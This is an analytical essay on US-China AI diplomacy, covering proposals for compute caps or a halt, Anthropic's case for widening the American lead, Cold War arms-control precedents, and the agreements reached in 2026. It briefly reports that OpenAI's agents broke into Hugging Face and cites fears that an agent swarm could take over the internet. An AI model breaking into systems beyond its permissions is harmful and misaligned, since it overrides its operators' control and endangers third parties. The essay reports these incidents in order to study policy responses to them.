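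Scher and colleagues would follow these steps with confidential yearly disclosures about each country's most consequential systems, including the location and capacity of the data centres that run them, and advance notice of large training runs. With these disclosures, the United States would start to give up something of military value, because an adversary could use a list of data centres to choose targets.

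A cap on training runs would directly reduce the American lead. Suppose American laboratories can do training runs ten times as large as Chinese ones. Under a cap that both countries can reach, their largest runs would be the same size, and the American advantage in training compute would be gone. The United States could still run more copies of its models, because the cap wouldn't limit their use. Progress would also continue as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a run at the cap after two years would achieve what took nine times as much compute at the start.

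China, as the follower, might accept a cap, since it would give up only training runs it can't yet do. But it also has a strong incentive to cheat, because a secret run above the cap could put it ahead for the first time. American laboratories could cheat too, and probably have more chips to do it with. Verification lets each side see whether the other is complying, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that enforcement has to punish cheating, most obviously through severe economic sanctions.

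**A halt** would require the United States to give up any prospect of extending its lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, because a cap on training runs alone would still allow such gains. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

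Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s working constantly on 8-bit numbers would need about a year to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cheater would have to hide many such groups or wait a very long time.

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition of countries in a halt. They estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China halted, another country would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment would continue under the coalition, but they would be aimed mainly at countries that stayed out, and China would help to enforce them.

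China's reasons for stopping while it was behind are harder to see. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party cares most about staying in power, and that an out-of-control AI system could threaten its rule as surely as any protest. The party probably trusts its own laboratories and worries more about an American one rushing out a dangerous model. If so, Beijing would benefit a good deal from a halt that bound American companies. This is an American reading of Chinese interests, and party leaders may instead conclude that catching up first would protect them better.

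Enforcement is the most dangerous part of the plan. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and finally military strikes on its data centres, which the others would agree not to treat as aggression. A country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or permanently disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about a similar proposal that relies on threats of sabotage between rivals. As projects became harder to sabotage, missiles might be the only option left, and a government could fire on a data centre by mistake. Inspectors would reduce that risk among members of a halt, but not for a country that was outside it or had expelled them.

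Halting AI would also delay its possible benefits, in medicine for example. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), most proposals for limits include an eventual end because of these lost benefits. Scher and colleagues would wait until alignment researchers had been solving problems successfully for years, and they expect that the halt might last decades. They accept that even five years might reduce the danger substantially, but they would prepare for longer because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders could end the halt early if it turned out to be easy. That is reasonable, but people who are ill now could miss treatments that AI would have helped develop, and the longer the halt lasted, the more governments would be tempted to leave it.

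## The case for building a lead first and negotiating from it

The United States would lose its lead at the outset under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. Other people who fear losing control of AI would rather widen the lead first by keeping advanced chips out of China until American models are well ahead. They would then use that lead to get an agreement on safety. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have published the fullest versions of this plan.

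### Anthropic's plan

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, compares two futures. In one, Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind in 2028, because they can still smuggle or rent American chips and distil American models. In the other, the US government has closed those routes and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead.

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and thinks the prospects for such talks are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It expects a commanding lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, military competition and trade. It also warns that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly.

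Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument the same day, while American and Chinese officials were discussing AI at a summit in Beijing. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent thought Beijing wanted to talk because the US was ahead. But the talks were about keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, which both governments would probably want whoever was ahead.

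By September Amodei was also worried about how fast American companies were moving. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He was alarmed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and thought a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

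Amodei wants companies to slow down without stopping. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile commentary, quotes him as saying that democracies' slowdown must be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian countries. If American companies slowed by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects would overtake them, take the same risks with alignment, and perhaps gain military dominance.

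So the plan depends on denying China chips. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry replied that Amodei's essay proved the US was pursuing "technological hegemony". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) summarises his third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

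A lead of 12 to 24 months would allow the extra year or two that Amodei wants. It is less clear what China would gain. Amodei said more about that in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), which proposed that a coalition of democracies delay its rivals' access to chips while sharing AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped that even its worst adversaries would eventually prefer to accept the same bargain and stop competing. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a later essay in which he still wanted democracies to share supply chains and deny them to adversaries.

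Amodei thinks some agreements between equals may be possible. He told CBS News that the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, he also thinks a temporary halt might be worth considering if the other major countries joined, but doubts that it would last.

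### What a lead might do

Strength could help in at least four ways, and they require different things from the United States.

A US lead can make China worse off without an agreement. If Chinese leaders expect to fall further behind every year, they may prefer a mediocre deal to none. But this works only if signing would improve their position. Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "one more step and I shoot" is a useful threat only if the other person believes that stopping will keep him safe. If Washington would withhold chips from China with or without an agreement, the shortage gives Beijing no reason to sign.

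NIPP (2026) thinks China already wants international limits on AI, partly because it is behind and partly because it expects to cheat while Americans obey the rules. If NIPP is right about the first reason, the United States already has a big enough lead to bring China to the table and instead needs a better way to catch cheating.

A lead can also provide something to trade. The United States could offer chips, rented compute or restraint in its own training in return for inspections in China. Amodei's promise not to loosen export controls rules out offering chips, but not restraint. Under his plan, American companies would slow down by as much as the lead allowed, whatever China did. Washington could then offer to slow down further if China slowed down too. China would still be behind, but both countries would have more time to make AI safe. This is probably the most coherent reading of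 his third step, though he doesn't spell it out.

A lead gives the country that holds it time for safety work without any negotiation. How much time depends on how fast the follower catches up, and the follower may slow down too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that if American companies went more slowly, Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If the lead were nine months, and Chinese progress fell to two-thirds of its normal speed while American companies stood still, China would need thirteen and a half months to catch up, so the United States could safely wait that long instead of nine months.

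Most of the precautions now under discussion would use up much less than that. *Part 2* proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much better model to help build the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has already delayed training its next model. Lifland calculates that this six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*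 estimates that the safety rules campaigners have actually asked for would use up only 1 or 2 percent of a tenfold advantage in compute.

Lifland and his colleagues, however, think that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any lead the United States is likely to have. So the case for widening the lead to gain time depends on how much time safety work needs. It is strongest if the work needs around one or two years, as Amodei believes. If a few months are enough, the present lead may already cover them, and if the work takes a decade, even a two-year lead would be far too short and only an agreement would help.

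Finally, if the US held a lead, China's government might see no chance of catching up and stop paying for the attempt. But a lead of 12 to 24 months would mean only that China reached the same capabilities later. To convince Beijing that it would never reach them, the US would have to keep widening its lead, and Anthropic expects AI-assisted research to turn an advantage in compute into a durable one. Bauschard warns that the prospect of a growing lead might also frighten a rival into acting early.

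The United States can't get the full benefit of all these effects at once. Suppose it has an 18-month lead and its companies spend 12 months of it on safety. That leaves six months to pressure China or to trade away in negotiations. If the government refuses to let the lead shrink at all, it can no longer offer to slow down.

### Acheson and Bell

Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, said in February 1950 that the way to deal with the Soviet Union was to create "situations of strength". The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb less than six months earlier. Acheson thought the Soviets exploited weakness wherever they found it. He argued that the West should first repair its defences and support vulnerable countries, and that useful agreements might follow.

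Coral Bell, an Australian scholar of international relations, traced this idea through the following decade in *Negotiation from Strength* (1962). Western leaders used it to justify building up their forces and to explain why they were not yet ready to bargain. The day when they would be strong enough kept moving further into the future. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union acquired hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, which reduced the West's existing advantage.

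Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, saw this danger early. In October 1948 he argued that the West should settle its disputes with Moscow while it alone had the atomic bomb. The monopoly ended ten months later. A government that expects to be stronger next year always has a reason to put off negotiating, and people usually recognise the peak of an advantage only after it has passed.

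### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The United States made one offer during its atomic monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production. The authority would punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the system of control was working.

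A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and only then work out how to check compliance. Each side was asking the other to take the bigger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have opened their country to inspectors and given up their own project while the Americans still had bombs. Even after destroying those bombs, the Americans would have known how to make more. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviets were building a bomb in secret.

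Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until the United States could be sure nobody else could arm against it. The commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. Soviet physicists started their first nuclear reactor that same week, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

The American lead didn't produce limits here, even though the United States had offered in principle to give it up entirely. The Soviets expected the monopoly to be temporary, so they preferred to refuse the offer. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and might have refused even if the sequence of steps had been more generous. Amodei's plan has the same timing problem. A rival that expects to catch up within two years has a reason to hold out unless the other side offers something valuable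 before then.

### Multiple warheads, 1968 to 1979

In August 1968 the United States began testing missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim them at different targets. The Soviets were about five years behind.

MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads, make striking first more attractive. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use up its whole force to destroy 500 silos. With ten warheads per missile, it could destroy all 1,000 silos using 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve.

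In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging President Nixon to propose that both countries suspend tests of MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. That month American negotiators offered the Soviets a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with on-site inspections. The Soviets, who disliked inspections, proposed a ban on making and deploying them that allowed testing to continue. The American proposal would have left only the United States with a nearly proven weapon, while the Soviet proposal would have let the Soviets complete their tests. Neither government tried very hard to reach a compromise, and the United States put its first MIRVs into service in June 1970.

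The US military had justified MIRVs partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty of 1972 largely removed that reason, but the United States kept adding warheads. The Soviets tested MIRVs in 1973 and deployed them soon afterwards. Their missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, so by the late 1970s strategists in the United States worried that the Soviet Union could destroy American silos in a surprise attack.

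The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits only once the Soviets were catching up. In November 1974 they agreed that each could have up to 1,320 missiles and bombers with multiple weapons, and they included that limit in the SALT II treaty of June 1979. The Senate never voted on the treaty, and the limit was higher than either country needed to threaten the other's silos. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser in 1970, said in 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully".

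This is the closest of the three cases to today's argument about AI. The leader was several years ahead in a technology, expected its lead to be useful, and kept the technology past the point when it would have given up least by accepting a ban. A few years later the rival had the same technology, and the weapon threatened both.

### Missiles in Europe, 1979 to 1987

In the best example for Anthropic's side, the United States started out behind. From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three warheads and could reach all of western Europe. NATO had no comparable land-based missile. On 12 December 1979 it agreed to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, and at the same time to offer talks that might make some or all of them unnecessary.

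In November 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither side have any land-based intermediate-range missiles. Many people thought he had chosen terms the Soviets were bound to refuse. In summer 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately sketched a compromise during a walk in the Jura mountains. Each side would have kept 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would have given up the Pershing II, the missile the Soviets feared most. Both governments rejected it.

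The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviets walked out of the talks. They returned in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became leader. On 8 December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviets had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846, with inspectors from each country monitoring the other.

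Those were almost exactly the terms Reagan had asked for in 1981, and it is hard to see why the Soviets would have scrapped the SS-20s if NATO had had nothing to scrap in return. People who favour negotiating from strength can fairly count this as a success. But NATO was matching a Soviet advantage, so the treaty is weak evidence of what a country could get by being far ahead. NATO had also said what it wanted in return for restraint before it deployed anything. The missiles alone didn't bring agreement, since the Soviets left the talks when they arrived. Gorbachev was also making other reforms, so we can't know how a more traditional Soviet leader would have acted.

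The process took eight years, which is a long time for a plan whose critical year is 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that earlier verification regimes, including the one for the INF Treaty, took decades to build and that "we don't have that long". Anthropic adds that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. If so, waiting for a bigger lead before working on inspections would waste time that neither side can spare. Engineers could start developing ways to check data centres now, without giving China any chips.

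### Whether the pattern holds

In these three cases, the side with an advantage got real limits only when it was ready to give up some of that advantage early enough for the rival to benefit. The Americans did this in 1987, when they scrapped their new missiles. In 1946 they offered to give up the bomb only at the end of the process, and in 1970 they offered to stop tests they had already largely completed.

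Some older agreements fit this pattern. When Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the Washington naval conference in November 1921, he offered to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, some still under construction. The Soviets accepted the limits in the ABM Treaty only after Congress had begun to pay for an American system, and the United States then gave up most of what it had planned.

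The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground, is a harder case. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Senate that it would prolong American technological superiority, so the United States thought it was limiting its rival without losing its lead. But it had already made a concession in June, two months before the signing, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. The Soviets also had reason to think that they were ahead in very large bombs.

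The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a clearer exception, because the United States kept its own weapons. The treaty promises civilian technology, and the United States also offered its allies military protection. But most of the countries that accepted were not US rivals. China, a rival that was far behind, refused to join until 1992, long after it had built its own bomb.

So a leader has to offer something the other side values, though not always part of its advantage. With a rival, it has usually had to give up some of that advantage. Three or four Cold War agreements are weak evidence for a rule about AI, and a rival may also accept limits for its own reasons, as Gorbachev did.

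Leaders have also found it easier to give up an advantage when they doubted they could afford it. Congress was reluctant to pay for Hughes's battleships and Nixon's missile defences. Chip denial costs the US Treasury very little, and private companies pay for the data centres behind the US lead, so American leaders are unlikely to trade that lead away to save money. They might do it out of fear of the technology itself, a motive that was much weaker in 1921 and 1972.

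### When the widening would stop

Anthropic's target is a lead of 12 to 24 months, but in the future it hopes for, the lead has reached that size by 2028 and is still "growing". The company dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects an ongoing contest for advantage instead. It calls the lead it wants "near-term", which suggests that the policy might end one day, but it gives no date or condition for relaxing the controls. Amodei doesn't give one in his essays either. He says how far American companies may slow down, but not what China could do to get chips.

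His support for new laws would make it harder to trade chip access for inspections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that *Part 2* backs the three chip measures now before Congress. Those include the AI Overwatch Act's ban on Blackwell-class chips, which a president could not lift alone in exchange for inspections. That might strengthen the US threat to withhold chips, since Beijing could no longer hope that a president would give way in trade talks, but it would also make any US promise to lift the ban less credible.

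While a government waits to bargain with an advantage, the people who benefit from it start to defend it. In 1973 Kissinger helped save the American long-range cruise missile programme, partly to have something to trade with the Soviets. The armed services then decided they wanted the missiles, and he could no longer offer them. In AI, the defenders would include chipmakers with fewer Chinese competitors, laboratories with fewer rivals, and military commanders who have built their plans around better models.

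The United States could announce a condition for its stopping point, which China could meet only by changing its behaviour. Anthropic could reasonably object to announcing a date, because that would tell China exactly how long to hold out. NATO announced a condition in 1979, and the Soviets eventually met it. Today the United States might offer to allow a set number of chips into any Chinese data centre that gave outside evaluators the access Anthropic now gives its own. Bauschard's objections point to another kind of condition. He asks what the United States should lead in, by how much and for how long, and suggests looking at specific gaps, such as whether one country could launch cyber attacks that the other could not detect or recover from. A government that had closed its own dangerous gaps in defence would have less reason to keep widening the lead.

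Lifland and his colleagues would reverse the order of the plan. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research, going as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. The United States would therefore make the first concession while it still had a lead, and would use that lead only if diplomacy failed.

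Under their plan, an American pause would also use up the lead while diplomats talked, and the United States would have to resume after some months or fall behind. The plan needs leaders who want a deal as well, but before the September summit, experts told Forlini (2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*) that neither president was likely to agree to one.

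## China's position and what the two governments have agreed

A US plan to negotiate with China from strength depends partly on how China sees that strength. Chinese officials describe the US chip controls as an attempt to dominate AI and say every country has a right to develop the technology. They also say AI must stay under human control, which is the part of their position closest to the American debate about shared risk.

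### Beijing's case

China set out most of this position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023, a day after BIS tightened its chip rules. The initiative says countries of every size, strength and social system have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It also asks developers to always keep AI under human control.

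The official wording has hardly changed since. In November 2026 a reporter asked the foreign ministry about an AI supply chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI the common wealth of all humanity and said that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles (Zeng 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

The right to develop helps explain why China prefers to discuss AI at the United Nations. Another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said in September that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Developing countries that want better AI of their own have a reason to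 support this right at the UN, and it is also an argument against chip controls.

The same principle could make mutual limits harder to agree on. In 1963 the Chinese government called the Partial Test Ban Treaty a fraud that would protect the existing powers' nuclear monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the next year. Beijing would probably make a similar complaint about any AI agreement that froze an American lead. A training cap set at a level Chinese laboratories could reach would avoid this problem.

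Chinese leaders talk about AI risk more readily than President Trump does. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. After the September summit in Washington, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for human control with Trump's repeated dismissal of the idea that AI could threaten humanity. But a country that is behind gives up little by calling for caution, and "human control" is vague enough to include the party's control over what chatbots tell the public, which Chinese regulations already require.

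Some Chinese scientists have endorsed much more specific limits on AI than either government has adopted. In March 2024 a group that included Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, met Western researchers in Beijing and signed a joint statement on "red lines". One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

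### The answer to Amodei

Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier appeared on a Saturday in September 2026, and by Monday the Chinese commerce ministry had condemned it. Stan observes that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as White House policy. That was wrong at the time, but two months later Washington restricted rented compute, one of the things Amodei had asked for. Chinese readers may therefore find the distinction between Anthropic's wishes and American policy less important than Americans do.

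The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, also published objections from three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, called the proposal groundless and hostile. He said Amodei admits that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict chips, computing power and models to slow China down and widen the American lead.

Wanting both is not contradictory, since Amodei's slowdown depends on the American lead. Xiang's objection is much stronger as a point about incentives. Under unconditional denial, Beijing has nothing to gain by cooperating, and officials who distrust Washington have a good argument against cooperation.

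Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A customer who can run a good Chinese model cheaply has less reason to pay for Claude, so a policy that holds back Chinese laboratories would probably help Anthropic's sales. This commercial interest is a reason to check Amodei's claims against other evidence, but it doesn't make them false. Some people with no stake in Anthropic also favour chip controls.

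Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics and other physical uses of AI in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as the technology that will decide national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary company. If he is right, foreign governments will treat even sincere safety proposals from Anthropic as moves by the American state. The same reasoning applies to Chinese companies, whose reassurances American officials already discount.

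A party newspaper chose to print these views, so they are better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of the range of Chinese opinion.

### China's own controls

China restricts exports too, and its strongest position is in minerals. It refines around 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. It also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which are needed for some specialised chips. China began requiring licences to export those two metals in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of both metals to American buyers, though it suspended the ban a year later.

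In April 2025, during the tariff war, China required licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. In October it announced much broader rules, ten days after BIS had extended its Entity List to companies owned by firms already on it. A foreign manufacturer would have needed Chinese permission to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of its value. Licence applications connected with advanced chips, or with AI that had potential military uses, would have faced case-by-case review. The rules closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, which Beijing had denounced for years.

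China suspended the October rules for a year as its part of the trade truce. In September 2026 the two presidents extended the truce by two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The extension appears to carry the suspension into January 2027. The April licences stayed in place, and the White House was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels".

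The newest restrictions, which the commerce ministry proposed on 16 October 2026, are export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, though foreigners could still use one through a website or an app. The draft excludes technology that is already public, so it would not affect the open-weight models that have spread Chinese AI around the world. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

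The ministry says the draft is partly meant to prevent misuse, and that most AI technology will remain free to export. But neither the mineral rules nor the draft offers easier terms to a foreign laboratory that tests its models more carefully, and neither puts a matching limit on China. Judged by whether they seek an advantage or reduce shared risk, they look much like the American rules. China defends its rules as a response to Washington, and the dates in 2024 and 2025 support that fairly well. The AI draft fits less well, because it came a month before the American rule on rented compute and in the middle of a truce.

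### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Xi and President Biden had agreed to them the previous November. Chhabra, now at Anthropic, co-led the American delegation. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their AI industry. The governments issued no joint statement and never held a second round under Biden.

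The two governments' one substantive agreement came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

Talks under Trump began at the Beijing summit in May 2026, where he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Two months later, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had announced few details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York on the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the session as part of the regular trade consultations.

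An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai had predicted this change. Diplomats and science officials ran the Geneva talks, but trade negotiators now run the AI agenda because they meet often and already know each other. The analysis predicted that the dialogue would therefore lean towards export controls and the governance of models. That could help, since the same people discuss safety and bargain over chips. But safety could also have to compete for time with trade issues such as soybeans and tariffs.

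At the September summit the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

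Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the presidents' next meeting would "advance" the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* still described the talks as upcoming.

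Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or published any shared testing methods by early December. Officials may have counted the presidents' conversation as the November round, met privately, or missed the date.

Bessent described the main result in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention military AI, but quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. So the military pledge rests on one American official's description, though Beijing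 doesn't seem to have disputed it.

### What the agreements limit

The Lima statement covers the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It probably didn't change either country's plans, since neither was known to be handing that decision to a machine, but each side can now hold the other to a public promise. The statement does not restrict AI in the systems that warn of an attack or advise a commander. A president with ten minutes to act on an AI system's warning would still control the decision, but might have little chance to question the warning.

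Bessent first said the Shenzhen pledge covered "any military decisions", which would include a drone choosing its own target. Later in the same interview he spoke of "major" military operations, which might allow thousands of such drones once a general had approved the attack. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. Nobody could easily inspect a drone's software to find out whether a person had approved each strike.

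The two governments have not published criteria for using the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The published terms of the AI channel would not have required the United States to report last summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

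A channel also works only if the other side answers. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) sensibly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis begins.

None of these agreements limits the size of a training run, the number of chips a country may own, or the release of a dangerous model. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. The two governments have agreed on some communication and two rules of conduct, with no verification.

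Xi and Trump also agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Chinese officials use the phrase much more broadly than Schelling's idea of stability, which is about removing the incentive to strike first or race. In Xinhua's account, the discussion of the relationship also covers trade, drug enforcement, online fraud and Taiwan, and the phrase seems to mean that relations should be calm and predictable. A negotiator who assumed Schelling's meaning could misread what China had accepted.

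### Talks and controls in the same months

Washington has usually tightened its controls within weeks of a conversation about AI safety, and Beijing has sometimes done the same.

| Talks | Controls at about the same time |
|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | A week earlier, the US revoked some licences to supply Huawei |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | On 2 December the US restricted high-bandwidth memory; China banned gallium and germanium sales to the US the next day |
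| Beijing, May 2026 | BIS reminded exporters that licence rules follow a company's headquarters |
| Washington, September 2026 | On 16 October China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | The US rule on rented compute took effect the same day |

The US has also left some access open during this period. The rule that let Nvidia sell H200s to China is still in force, and the presidents extended the truce, which included the suspension of the ownership rule.

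Bessent sees no conflict between the talks and the controls. In the interview after Shenzhen he said that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition", and that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Former officials have defended the talks on similar grounds. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue lets Americans see where Chinese AI is going and understand its vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That gives American hawks a good reason to support the talks, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to disclose as little as possible.

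The best evidence for compatibility is that China took part in the Shenzhen meeting. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan, so it has been willing to halt talks on one issue over a dispute about another. It didn't do so over the rented-compute rule, although the US announced the rule three days before the presidents met. China apparently valued the talks, or the wider truce, more than a protest.

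The other reading is that the talks survive because they require so little of either side. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the presidents holding hands and briefly hugging while AI chips and export controls remained in dispute. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) identifies mistrust and competition as obstacles to even an alert system. A government that expects its rival to exploit any disclosure will agree to a phone line long before it agrees to inspections.

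Factors other than the controls could also explain why the agreements are thin. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and he might have felt the same if China could buy every chip it wanted. China has disliked foreign inspectors since long before the 2022 controls. The US also loosened its rules on the H200 chip in January 2026, and the Beijing summit four months later produced only a promise to talk. This is weak evidence against the controls as the cause, because the US never made access to the chips conditional on safety commitments.

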